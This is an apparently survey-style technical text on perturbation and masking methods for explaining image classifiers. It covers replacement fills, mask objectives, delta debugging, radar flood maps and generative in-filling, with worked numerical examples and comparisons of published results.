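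Altering the picture can also test another method's claim about which parts matter. Contrastive excitation backprop, which traces the evidence for a class backwards through the network, highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box there, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it sharply. The bumper evidently did not support the prediction, at least when blur was the replacement. But this is one picture, and the test and the search that produced their mask both used blur.

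### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal objected that a search on one image fits the mask too closely to that image. It then needs a heavy smoothness penalty to prevent artefacts, which leaves the mask blurry. They instead trained a second network that takes an image and a class and draws the mask in one step. As they wanted a single region that is both sufficient and destroying, their objective has four terms:

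λ₁ · TV(m) + λ₂ · (average of m) − log f(xₘ) + λ₃ · f(x₁₋ₘ)^λ₄

The first term, the total variation TV(m), adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. The second term penalises the size of the kept region. The third is large when the classifier cannot recognise the class from the kept region, and the fourth is large when it can still recognise the class from the rest of the input.

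The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, so the last term still falls noticeably when its probability is already low. Lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the term from about 0.25 to about 0.06, whereas without the exponent it would fall by less than 0.01. The size term has a printed weight of 0.001 and the average of m is at most 1, so size mainly decides between masks that do about equally well on the other terms.

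Dabkowski and Gal trained the masking network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. At first it always outlined the most prominent object, whichever class they requested. To correct this, they requested a wrong class 30% of the time and in those cases applied only the size penalty, so that the best mask for a wrong class was an empty one. They also varied the fill at random, using a blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. They report that this greatly improved the masks, because the network could no longer adapt to one particular fill.

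A pattern of swirls that fools the classifier on one cup is unlikely to work on another picture, so a masking network has difficulty learning such patterns. It is also fast, processing more than a hundred images per second. But its masks reflect the masking network as well as the classifier. A masking network that has learned where objects usually are can draw a neat outline even if the classifier uses only part of the object, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that theirs may have biases.

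Their main comparison doesn't settle the matter. They drew a box around each mask and counted how often it failed to match the box people had drawn around the object. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, the error was 36.9% for the masking network and 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. But a mask that correctly shows the classifier needs only a dog's face would count as an error if the human box contained the whole dog.

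Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, measured which parts of this approach matter. With a fixed classifier, masking networks trained only to preserve the prediction, or only to destroy it, had box errors of about 40% to 41%. The best combination of the two aims reduced the error to 35.7%. Errors fell further when they kept training the classifier on masked images alongside the masking network. But they point out that the mask then shows what any classifier of that kind might use, which may be inadequate for explaining the one that made the prediction.

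### Fixing the area instead of penalising it

The weight λ on size often has a large effect on the answer. Suppose that the best regions of four sizes leave the following probabilities, and that we minimise λ times the number of replaced cells plus the probability:

| Cells replaced | Probability left | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.005 | Total, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
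| 50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | **0.55** | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 150 | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.80 | 3.05 |

The lowest total, in bold, is at 150 cells when λ = 0.001, 50 cells when λ = 0.005 and no cells when λ = 0.02. The network, picture and fill are the same in all three cases.

No value of the weight λ makes the region of 100 cells the best choice. It scores better than the region of 50 cells only if λ is below 0.002, and better than the region of 150 cells only if λ is above 0.003. But it is the right answer for a user who wants the smallest region that brings the probability below 0.25.

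Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), argued that a weighted sum of size, smoothness and score has no clear meaning because the three have no common unit. They instead fix the area, for example at 10% of the picture, and look for the mask of that area that preserves the highest score. Unlike a given λ, a fixed area means the same thing for every picture. They repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, usually the score of the unaltered picture. The same procedure finds destroying regions if the search minimises the score outside the mask.

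To hold the area fixed, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values and compare them with the list that a mask of exactly the right area would give. For five pixels and an area of 40%, that list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) has a squared difference of 0.22 from it, while a mask with 0.98 everywhere has one of about 2.9. The comparison therefore also prevents the mask from changing every pixel slightly. The squared difference still has a weight in the objective, but they set this weight so high that the area is almost exact and the weight's precise value has little influence.

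One method builds smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. Each active point on a coarse grid produces a disc with a soft edge, and where discs overlap, the mask takes the higher value. This removes the need to weight a smoothness penalty, but the width of the disc, the strength of the blur and the threshold are still choices about which alterations count.

Keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring the best 20% of the photograph lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Fong and colleagues also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation pictures, larger areas preserved higher scores, up to the reported area. If they used the six areas above, this test was easy, because a picture whose reported area is 10% has only one smaller area and passes automatically.

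Fixing the area doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best mask of that area. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result of a gradient search varies with the random seed. Their method looks for a sufficient region, adjusting its size during the search and penalizing larger regions. For the same network and picture, two masks from different seeds shared about 60% of their combined area. Masks for two different networks shared only 13%, so the result depended much more on the network than on the seed. Their fill mixes a blurred copy of the picture with a heavily distorted one, and they caution that a region is sufficient only with that fill.

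### Searching by dividing the input

Other methods need no gradient and test whole groups of features, then divide the groups that seem to matter. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) start with 16 large squares, replace each in turn, and split those with the largest effects into quarters. For a picture 8,192 pixels wide, testing every 32-pixel square takes 65,537 runs of the model. By their formula, the search takes at most 89 runs if no more than three squares per level need splitting.

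The saving depends on assuming that a square with little effect contains nothing important. Danese and colleagues note that this assumption fails when evidence is duplicated. In the photograph with two Pomeranians, covering either dog leaves the score almost unchanged, so the first round gives no reason to search either area more closely.

Methods that test combinations can handle such a picture. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and explores several promising combinations at once. It accepts a combination if the classifier retains at least 90% of its score with the rest blurred and no smaller part of the combination meets that threshold. One picture often yields several such combinations. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) repeatedly divides the picture at random,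 ranks the pixels by the results and then extracts a sufficient set, which is only approximately minimal. The classifier's confidence in this set is sometimes very low because the method requires only that the predicted class stays the same.

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, adapted delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the parts that cause the crash. Here the outcome to preserve is the prediction. Suppose there are eight units and the prediction needs only units 2 and 4:

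1. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but removing 5 to 8 does not, so the algorithm discards 5 to 8.
2. Removing either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so the algorithm tests smaller groups and finds that it can discard unit 1.
3. After another round of splitting, it discards unit 3. Removing either 2 or 4 now changes the prediction, so it stops.

Delta debugging returns a 1-minimal set, meaning that removing any single unit from it changes the prediction. This need not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose there are four units, and the prediction stays the same if unit 1 is present or if units 3 and 4 both are. The algorithm first tries removing units 1 and 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and ends with {3, 4}. The smallest sufficient set is {1}, but the algorithm discarded unit 1 in its first step. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, whereas the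 number of tests delta debugging needs grows at most with the square of the number of units.

For networks whose last step adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and state that the result is still 1-minimal. This can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose the predicted class's lead over its rival is a constant −3 plus contributions of 2, −3 and 5 from three units, for a total of 1. Removing the first unit makes the lead negative, so the algorithm keeps it. It then discards the second, which raises the lead to 4, and keeps the third. But the third unit alone gives a lead of 2, so the first is no longer needed and a second pass would have removed it.

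This method works on units inside the network rather than on pixels. In convolutional networks, the units are feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where the network has detected some pattern. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, they are the network's internal descriptions of the patches. Khadka and colleagues remove a unit by setting it to zero, which they consider a more natural replacement than any pixel colour. Where the network only adds up contributions, this removes the unit exactly, because its term drops out of the sum. In a transformer, a description made of zeros still takes part in the calculations that combine the patches, so zero is just another replacement value.

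On 1,000 chest X-rays, their highlighted areas overlapped radiologists' boxes better than those of seven related methods. The ratio of shared to combined area was 0.26, against 0.18 for the next best method. They draw these areas by enlarging the selected units to the size of the picture. Each unit near the end of a network combines information from a large part of the image, so even when the selected units are sufficient, the highlighted pixels may not be if the rest of the picture is replaced.

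## Fixed replacements: black, grey, blur and noise

Suppose a model reads two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the score 0.4 + x₂ − x₁. The prediction is positive when the score is above 0.5, so the input (0, 0.3), which scores 0.7, gets a positive prediction. The table gives the score after we replace one or both pixels with each of three shades.

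| Fill | Score after replacing x₁ | Score after replacing x₂ | Score after replacing both | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | {2} |
| 0.15 (dark grey) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | {1, 2} |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | {1} |

If we replace one pixel at a time, black flips the prediction only at x₂, and mid-grey flips it only at x₁. Replacing either pixel alone with dark grey does not flip it.

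A black fill misses x₁ because x₁ is already black, so replacing it changes neither the input nor the score. The same holds for any model and any feature that already equals the fill, however much the model depends on it. No smallest destroying region can contain such a feature, because leaving it out gives the same altered input. For the same reason, no smallest sufficient region can contain it, and its Shapley value is zero.

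In this model, replacing a pixel lowers the score by its weight times the difference between its value and the fill. With a fill of r, the score drops by r for x₁ and by 0.3 − r for x₂. The two weights have the same size, so the fill alone decides which pixel looks more important. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a black fill favours bright pixels in photographs, and that explanations chosen to do well with this fill often leave out dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog.

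### Features that already match the fill

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, made this argument about integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a reference image r to the input x and accumulates the gradient of the score along the way:

importance of feature i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The first factor is zero wherever the input already has the reference's value. The method therefore assigned no importance to the black parts of a killer whale when the reference was black, a common choice. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

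Their second example is a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference value and a patient's blood sugar are both zero, the method gives blood sugar an importance of zero, although that level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues note that the inventors of integrated gradients accepted this behaviour, because the reference stands for missing information and a method shouldn't assign importance to missing features. But an empty area can also be evidence. Hsieh and colleagues show a white handwritten "2" on a black background. Certain black areas matter because filling them with white would turn the digit into a "0", an "8" or a "9", but a black fill can't reveal this because it leaves those areas unchanged.

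A feature can lose importance just by being close to the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose states form two lobes. With the average state as the reference, the importances were roughly symmetrical between the lobes. With a reference in the left lobe, they were close to zero for states near it and grew towards the right lobe.

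Sturmfels and colleagues compared several ways to avoid the problem. One is to replace each pixel with the permitted value farthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its replacement. But the reference is then a crude negative of the picture and still contains a lot of information about it. Another is to use random noise, which matches some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random references reduces the effect of these matches.

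Hsieh and colleagues look for the smallest change within a region that alters the prediction, rather than replacing the region with a fill. They count the region as important if this change is small. In the two-pixel model, the pixels tie, because changing either one by 0.2 brings the score down to 0.5. But finding the smallest change in a neural network is NP-hard, so they estimate it with an adversarial attack, which gives only an upper limit on its size. Adversarial changes are also the kind that Fong and Vedaldi tried to keep out of their masks. Comparing the sizes of changes also requires a common scale, which pixels have but a patient's age and cholesterol level do not.

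### What each rule leaves and what it adds

The common fixed rules differ in the value rᵢ they give to a replaced pixel. Fong and Vedaldi give formulas for a constant colour, noise and blur. *IBO* (2024), on microscope images of tissue, adds the average over the dataset and values drawn from the picture's own pixels. *REVEX* (2024), on video, describes filling a region with its own average colour.

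| Rule | Replacement value rᵢ | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | c, for example 0 for black | The region's outline, and any pixel that already has colour c | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| Dataset average | The average pixel value μ | The outline, and pixels near the average | A flat patch of typical brightness |
| Region average | The average of xⱼ over the region | The region's overall colour | A flat patch that matches the old colour |
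| Noise | A separate random draw ηᵢ for each pixel | The outline | A grainy texture |
| The picture's own values | A random draw from all the pixel values in the picture | The picture's mix of light and dark | A speckled texture |
| Blur | Σⱼ g(j − i) · xⱼ | Large shapes and broad areas of colour | An out-of-focus look |

In the last row, g is a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1, so each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A wider bell gives a stronger blur, and Fong and Vedaldi use a standard deviation of 10 pixels. In their version, a fractional mask value narrows the bell instead of mixing in the original pixel.

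Each replacement rule has little effect on regions that already resemble its replacement. Filling a region with its average colour changes nothing if the region is one solid colour, even if the model relies on that colour. Blur changes little where pixels resemble their neighbours, so Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred reference favours fine detail.

Dabkowski and Gal give a seashore and mountains as examples of pictures from which blur removes little. A calculation shows why. If a picture consists of smooth stripes that repeat every L pixels, a bell-shaped blur with standard deviation σ multiplies their contrast by

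exp(−2π²σ² / L²)

At σ = 10, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, those repeating every 50 pixels keep 45%, and those repeating every 100 keep 82%. The fur on a dog's face disappears, but a band of sea below a band of sky survives almost intact. If the score for "seashore" barely falls when we blur the whole picture, the network may still depend entirely on the sea and sky, because both remain visible.

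A plain colour removes the old content completely but can bring in new content, which Dabkowski and Gal call introduced evidence. For instance, a green patch may look like grass to the classifier, which raises the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". If the patch covers part of a giraffe, this increase may offset some of the drop caused by hiding that part, making the part look less important than it was.

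As with the grey square, a single score can't separate the effect of the fill from the loss of the original content. In the two-pixel model, replacing x₂ with mid-grey raised the score from 0.7 to 0.9 because the fill was stronger evidence for a positive prediction than the original pixel. Searching for a mask can worsen this problem by shaping the fill into artefacts, and some classifiers react to the masking pattern itself, whatever its colour.

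### Radar images, where no value is neutral

*IBO* describes the dataset average as a neutral replacement. That description is harder to defend when each pixel is a physical measurement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. The satellite sends out pulses and measures how much of each returns. Calm water looks dark because it reflects most of a pulse away from the satellite, while rougher land returns more and looks brighter.

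A fill in such an image therefore resembles some kind of surface. The lowest value looks like water, and the average background value looks like ordinary land. The network has only two classes, water and background, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. Noise was not neutral either, since in early trials the network consistently labelled noisy regions as water, whatever they had shown before.

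The network is a U-Net, a common design that gives every pixel its own class probabilities. Schlegel and Hänsch trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods. To measure a patch's relevance, they replaced it and averaged the fall in the probability of water over all the pixels outside the patch that the network had labelled as water. The result therefore measures the patch's influence on the water predicted elsewhere in the image. A patch with a positive value supported the prediction, and one with a negative value disturbed it.

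They compared five replacement rules:

- *Channel minimum* fills the patch with the lowest pixel value in that image channel.
- *Class mean* fills it with the average value of one class, here the background.
- *Stochastic constant* fills it with one random value, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels around the patch.
- *Patch substitution* inserts a randomly chosen patch from another image.
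- *Pixel shuffling* keeps the patch's own pixels but puts them in random order.

The last three involve chance, so Schlegel and Hänsch repeated them several times and averaged the maps. Two of them use values from the surroundings or from other images, so they are not fixed fills as defined in the table above.

They also varied the patches. Some were squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, placed side by side or overlapping by half their width. Others were superpixels, irregular patches of similar size that follow the outlines in the image. Without overlap, each map requires 16 altered images with the largest squares and 4,096 with the smallest.

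When patches were filled with the class mean, larger patches produced larger relevance values because they change more of the image. But a large square placed over a narrow river also covers its banks, so its single relevance value can't separate the effect of the river from that of the banks. Superpixels that followed the river gave different values for the same stretch of water. Among patches of similar size, shape had little effect on the overall range of values.

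### When two settings contradict each other

To compare the replacement rules, Schlegel and Hänsch measured each pixel's distance from the nearest water's edge, negative inside the water and positive outside. For each rule, they then drew a two-dimensional histogram of distance and relevance. If two rules have similar histograms, they assign relevance to the same areas, such as the shore or water far from it. Schlegel and Hänsch compared the histograms by shape and did not use a correlation or other single measure of agreement.

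The maps also varied a lot from image to image, so the researchers sorted the images into five clusters based on the amount and shape of the water and the relevance values from the class-mean maps. The table shows the results for the water areas under two of the rules.

| Cluster | Share of the image under water | Water with class mean | Water with pixel shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Extremely high | Disturbs | Disturbs |
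| II | High | Supports | Disturbs |
| III | Moderate | Disturbs | Supports |
| IV | Low | Disturbs | Supports |
| V | Extremely low | Supports | Supports |

For the same network and images, the two rules give opposite results for water in three of the five clusters. The contradiction is clearest in cluster II. With the class mean, water supports the prediction and the background disturbs it, but shuffling reverses both effects.

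Most of this comes from what the two alterations do to a patch. Replacing a patch of water with the class mean turns it into smooth land. Shuffling the pixels of a patch in the middle of a lake leaves it dark and changes only the fine texture, so it still looks like water. But if the patch covers a narrow river and both banks, shuffling mixes land and water and the river disappears, so the shuffled maps highlight shorelines and small streams. These maps show how much the network depends on the arrangement of the pixels, and the class-mean maps show what happens when an area turns into average land.

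Filling patches with the channel minimum gave a third pattern, in which nearly all patches had positive relevance in every cluster and the background generally had more than the water. On land, this fill resembles very dark water, which lowers the network's confidence in the real water elsewhere. The background's high relevance is therefore due at least as much to the evidence the fill adds as to the evidence it removes.

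The stochastic constant and patch substitution gave maps close to those of the class mean. Most of the images are mainly land, so a random value or patch usually looks like land too. Agreement between these three rules is weak confirmation because all three mostly replace water with background.

Schlegel and Hänsch also tested the maps on 44 images with little cloud. They removed patches in order of relevance and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true water and equals 1 when they match perfectly. If a map ranks the right patches first, the score should fall early.

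With the channel-minimum maps, it stayed near 0.8 and dropped sharply only after they had removed about 60% of the image in cluster I, 70% in cluster II and 85–95% in clusters III and IV. With the class-mean maps, it fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% in cluster II and the first 10% in cluster V, but declined slowly in the other three. The shuffled maps did well in clusters III to V, with an area under the curve of about 0.3, and poorly in clusters I and II, with an area of about 0.7.

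In every case, the early drops came from maps that ranked water above the background. But the test repaints water with the average background value and then measures how much of the true water the network still finds, so it favours such maps almost by design. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the shuffled maps may do well for the wrong reason, since patches containing small streams rank high because shuffling breaks up their edges. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the fill used in a test can also change which explanation method comes out best.

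One network and one dataset can't show how common such reversals are. Clusters I and II also differ under the class mean partly because the sorting used the class-mean maps. The reversals between two rules within the same cluster don't have this problem and are strong evidence that the sign of a patch's importance can depend on the fill.

### The case for a fixed value

Fixed fills need little compute. A black or average-coloured patch takes one run of the model per region and no second model to generate the replacement, whereas random draws take several runs per region. Fixed fills are also easy to reproduce, because anyone with the same input and fill gets the same altered input, although noise also requires the same random draw. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind and that a study should report them. A single grey value is much easier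 to report than a trained image generator.

A fixed fill also gives the result a definite meaning, because it compares the input with another input that the user can inspect. In integrated gradients, the importances add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the scores of the input and the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* concludes that changing the reference changes the question. With the average climate state as the reference, the importances explain why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions. A doctor may similarly want to know why a patient's predicted risk is higher than that of a patient with average measurements. A reference with no such meaning, such as a black photograph, is harder to justify.

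The strongest argument for a fixed replacement is that it gives no importance to a feature that has no effect on the model's function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that occlusion with a fixed value satisfies this axiom, called Functional Null. If the model ignores a feature, changing that feature alone can't change the score. So if the score does change, the model must depend on the feature, even if the altered input could never occur in reality. A fixed fill therefore suits an auditor checking a lending model for a forbidden column.

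An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. The feature may have matched the fill, or other features may have supplied the same evidence. A second fill rules out the first explanation, since no pixel can be both black and white. In the two-pixel model, the black fill identifies x₂ and the white fill identifies x₁, so together they find both pixels the model uses.

But two fills still test only two values. Suppose a pixel is black, and a model's score is 1 when that pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Replacing the pixel with black or white leaves the score at 0, even though it depends entirely on that pixel. Only a mid-grey fill would reveal this dependence.

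## Replacements that look like real data

Black, grey and blurred patches seldom look like anything that could have been in the photograph. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for the region that would change the classifier's output most when replaced with alternatives that were plausible given the rest of the picture.

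Write K for the features that stay, R for the region that goes, and c for the predicted class. The score after removal is then an average:

p(c | x_K) = average of p(c | x_K, x_R), with x_R drawn from p(x_R | x_K)

Replacement can mean averaging the classifier's output over the plausible contents of the removed region x_R, weighted by their probability given the visible part x_K. Statisticians call this marginalising over x_R. Suppose the region covers a drake on a lake. The plausible alternatives might be open water 70% of the time, reeds 20% of the time and another drake 10% of the time, and the classifier might give "drake" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 for them. The score after removal is 0.014 + 0.010 + 0.090, or about 0.11. Nobody knows the true distribution p(x_R | x_K) for photographs, so a generative model trained to complete pictures from their visible part has to approximate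 it.

### One patch at a time

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, had already applied the same formula to one small patch after another. They started from a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which drew the removed feature from the data without regard to the other features. That is a poor approximation for pixels, which closely resemble their neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues instead filled each square of 10 by 10 pixels with values that fitted a border two pixels wide around it, using a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve for many variables at once). They drew ten fills per square, averaged the probabilities, and measured importance as

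log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes the odds from 9 to 1, which gives an importance of about 3.2. A negative value means that the patch counted against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the prediction, but parts of the body counted against it, probably because GoogLeNet took them as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf.

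Filling the patches from other photographs made areas that were easy to predict from their surroundings come out as important, for example in a picture of a saxophone. With fills that fit the surroundings, a pixel counts as important only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

The method is slow. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for the square, so trying ten fills at each position requires 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network. The method also misses evidence that appears twice in the picture, because it removes only one patch at a time.

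### A probability for every pixel

Chang and colleagues searched over whole regions, including disconnected ones. The soft masks of Fong and Vedaldi don't suit a generative model, because a pixel with a mask value of 0.6 is neither visible nor missing. Chang and colleagues therefore gave each pixel u a probability θᵤ of being kept and drew masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities. The search runs as follows:

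1. Set every θᵤ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding independently for each pixel whether to keep it.
3. Let the generator fill the missing pixels of each masked picture.
4. Run the classifier on the completed pictures, take the log-odds of the class, and add a penalty for size.
5. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent and return to step 2.

A random choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so step 5 uses a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution. The search used 300 batches and took about a minute per picture on one graphics processor. The final probabilities form the importance map. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimated gradient.

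The objectives are those given earlier for soft masks, with the log-odds as the score and an average over the sampled masks. The size penalty should therefore count replaced pixels when searching for a destroying region and kept pixels when searching for a sufficient region.

The published equations have the two size penalties swapped. In their formula for mixing picture and fill, 1 means "keep", as it does here. Under that convention, the objective for a destroying region penalises every pixel that stays, so replacing the whole picture would usually be the best solution. The objective for a sufficient region penalises every pixel replaced, which favours keeping everything. Both penalties would be correct if 1 meant "replace", so this looks like a slip in the notation rather than in the experiments.

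The averaging is also less thorough than the formula suggests. The strongest generator they used returns only one completed picture for a given picture and mask. For another generator, they found that its average prediction worked better than random samples. Most of the variety therefore comes from different masks rather than different fills for the same mask.

### Six fills and two measures

Chang and colleagues compared six fills on a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Three fills followed fixed rules and used the average colour, a blur, or a random colour with noise. The fourth was the average of the visible pixels in a 15-by-15 window. The other two came from trained networks. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The other was a generative adversarial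 network (GAN), which learns to make fills that a second network cannot tell from real pictures.

They judged the maps in two ways, both based on the smallest box around all pixels with θ above 0.5. The localisation error is Dabkowski and Gal's comparison with boxes drawn by people, in which a match means that the shared area is more than half of the combined area. The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. If the box covers a fraction a of the picture and the classifier gives the crop a probability p, the metric is

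log max(a, 0.05) − log p

Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a box covering 20% of the picture with p = 0.8 scores −1.39. If the classifier fails on the crop and gives p = 0.001, the same box scores 5.30, so one failure cancels nearly four successes.

| Source of the box | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
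| Random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Central box, half the picture | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Box drawn by people | 0.0% | 0.392 |

The GAN has the best saliency metric of the six fills and the worst localisation error. The error is probably high mainly because the GAN's boxes are small, which this test penalises even when the classifier needs only part of the object. On 1,971 pictures, the GAN maps had a smaller share of their area outside the human boxes than any other fill's maps, so they were not generally in the wrong place. Localisation error is also a weak test here, since a fixed box in the middle of every picture does almost as well as the best fill.

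One problem with the saliency metric is that cropping is also a replacement rule, which discards the surroundings and enlarges the object. Another is that the box must contain every marked pixel, so one stray mark in a corner can stretch it across the picture. A good value therefore shows that the map is compact and free of stray marks, but is only indirect evidence that the classifier used the marked pixels.

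The improvement depended on both the GAN and the dropout probabilities. On 1,000 pictures, the two together scored −0.092, while the same search with blur instead of the GAN scored 0.763. When Chang and colleagues combined the GAN with a soft mask, using a cut-off to decide which pixels were missing, the score ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the cut-off.

### Keeping the object or taking it out

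All these results come from the objective for a sufficient region. Chang and colleagues preferred it because searches for a destroying region produced more artefacts, especially when the fill was the average colour. They attribute this to the classifier's 1,000 classes, since evidence for any of the other 999 can lower the probability of the original class. A sufficient region has to preserve the probability of one particular class, which is less likely to happen by accident. They add that background textures may be easier for the generator to produce.

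Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, came to the opposite conclusion with the same GAN. It filled the hole with believable background when they removed a bird from an image, but when they kept the bird and used the GAN to replace the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. They point out that the GAN had never learned to generate a whole background around an object.

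They then added the GAN to three existing methods, leaving the rest unchanged. The first was the sliding grey square. The second, LIME, greys out random combinations of irregular patches and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. The third, MP2, is their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, which starts with nothing replaced and enlarges the region until the class probability falls to chance. They tested all three on 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The deletion score in the table is the area under the class probability curve as pixels are set to zero, most important first, so lower is better.

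| Method | Localisation error, original fill | With GAN | Deletion score, original fill | With GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |
| Chang and colleagues | – | 27.9% | – | 0.1638 |

The GAN improved every method, though some of the gains in localisation are small. The deletion score is the better evidence, because the deletion test fills the removed parts with zeros and so gives no advantage to maps made with a GAN. LIME with the GAN has the lowest deletion score, although Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the lowest score to MP2 with the GAN.

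Chang and colleagues' method has a localisation error of 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment and 57.0% in Chang and colleagues' own. Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best cut-off for each method on a separate set of pictures. Their test pictures were also easier, since using the whole picture as the box failed on 39.7% of them, compared with 59.7% of Chang and colleagues' pictures. Localisation errors from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

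Their comparison doesn't settle which objective is better, because MP2 also differs from the dropout search in how it adjusts the mask and when it stops. The two arguments are compatible, since the first concerns how easily a classifier can be misled and the second concerns what one particular generator can produce. A generator that could produce convincing backgrounds would overcome the second argument but not the first.

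Agarwal and Nguyen also provide the most direct evidence of what grey fills do to a classifier. They used LIME to make 100,000 partly greyed-out pictures from 200 originals. The classifier put about 20.5% of them in just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a frilly grey fungus. With GAN fills, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. In another test, on 1,000 pictures, they slid a large square over areas outside the object's bounding box. Grey squares changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and GAN fills changed it by 0.04.

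### When the generator paints the object back

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the classifier's probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When the GAN filled the same square with more freight car, the probability fell less. The hidden part may have been important to the classifier, but the method cannot detect this if the fill restores that part.

Better generators make this problem worse. The formula averages over plausible contents of the gap, and if the rest of the picture leaves only one possibility, a perfect generator restores it every time. Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generators do, which is true of how realistic the fills look but not of this problem. They also removed random pixels from 1,000 pictures and found that the classifier gave the correct class a much higher probability after VAE and GAN fills than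 after fixed ones. They took this as a sign that the fills were realistic, but restoring the removed evidence would give the same result.

The effect is weaker when the region covers the whole object. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the entire bird from 1,000 pictures and tested the results on a different classifier, Inception-v3. It recognised 92.3% of the originals, but only 26.4% after a blur, 13.3% after a grey fill, 8.9% after a GAN fill and 4.4% after noise. The GAN therefore seldom restored a bird when none of it remained visible. A search for a destroying region can also overcome the problem by enlarging the region until the visible part no longer reveals what was there, but the region may then include pixels that matter only because they help the generator restore the object.

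Another solution is to train the generator only on images without the object. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that detects masses in mammograms. They trained their generator on healthy scans only, so it fills every gap with healthy tissue. This changes the question again, from what else could plausibly be in the region to what the region would look like if it were healthy. That question is natural for a radiologist, but it requires a clear idea of what "without the object" means, and there may not be one for a landscape or a row of census data.

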